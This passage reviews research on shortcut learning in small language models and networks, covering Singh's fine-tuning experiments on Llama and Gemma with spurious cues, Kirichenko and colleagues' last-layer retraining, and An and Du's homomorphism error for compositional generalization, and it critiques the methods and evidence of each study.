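Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with three shortcuts. In one set of film reviews, negative reviews were in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third shortcut was word overlap in MNLI. When letter case matched the label in 99% of 2,000 training reviews, Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 93.2% without the shortcut to 49.0%, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

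In a second experiment, with 10,000 training examples, Singh added a penalty for overlap between the two directions. The table gives percentage accuracy on test data where the shortcut was absent or didn't predict the label.

| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 |
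| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Speaker label | Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| Speaker label | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 |

The measurements only weakly support Singh's conclusion that the penalty helps when the overlap is high and does nothing when it is low, as with the speaker labels. During training, the overlap in the deep layers was about 0.25 to 0.35 for capital letters, but only about 0.15 or less for both word overlap and speaker labels. Yet the penalty helped a lot with word overlap and not at all with speaker labels. The speaker labels also did harm in the first experiment, where they opened a 30-point gap between Llama's scores with and without the shortcut, twice the gap for word overlap.

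The gains need replication. Four of the six comparisons improved by exactly 10.0 points and the other two fell by exactly 0.2, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The probes for film reviews also used only 100 examples, each with more than a thousand activations. With so few examples, many different directions separate the labels perfectly, so the angle between two probes may depend heavily on how they were fitted.

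### Information that was never learned

Refitting the last layer can't help if the features lack the necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case when they trained small networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit above a harder image, much like those of Shah and colleagues. The label depended on the harder image. A new last layer could identify that image almost as well as a network trained on it alone when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, but not when the digit always matched and the harder image was a car or a truck.

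They also ran a control that most probing studies lack. They trained a network on the digits only, then fitted a new last layer to classify the harder images. It scored 61.4% on cars and trucks and 92.1% on coats and dresses. The network trained on both halves, with a digit that always matched the harder image, scored no higher on either pair. Its high score on clothes is therefore not evidence that it had learned anything about clothes, because features for recognising digits were enough to reach that score.

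The SCAN network that failed on "jump twice" had trained on "jump" only as a command on its own, and its internal state for the word was far from its states for other verbs. Adjusting the weight of existing features is unlikely to make "jump" similar to those verbs. The distance between states isn't conclusive, though, since a probe might still find some feature that they share.

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, try to measure such relations directly. If a network has learned what "twice" does, the same operation should turn its activation for "jump" into its activation for "jump twice", and its activation for "walk" into its activation for "walk twice". They train a small predictor to perform this operation and call its average squared error the homomorphism error.

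They tested this on small transformers trained from scratch on commands like those in SCAN. As they inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands, the error for words like "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on new, longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the results explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. When they added the error to the training loss, accuracy improved in nearly all comparisons (p = 0.023). Increasing the number of layers from one to ten barely changed accuracy or the error.

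The correlation is limited evidence because accuracy varied by only five points and the meaningless words could have affected both measures independently. A bigger problem is that An and Du define the error by taking the activation for "jump twice" to be the average of the activations for "jump" and "twice". In the version used for training, the predictor receives both activations, so it can succeed by averaging them whether or not the network has learned what "twice" does. A more convincing test would use the network's own state after reading the whole phrase, as Lake and Baroni did when they compared "jump" with other verbs.
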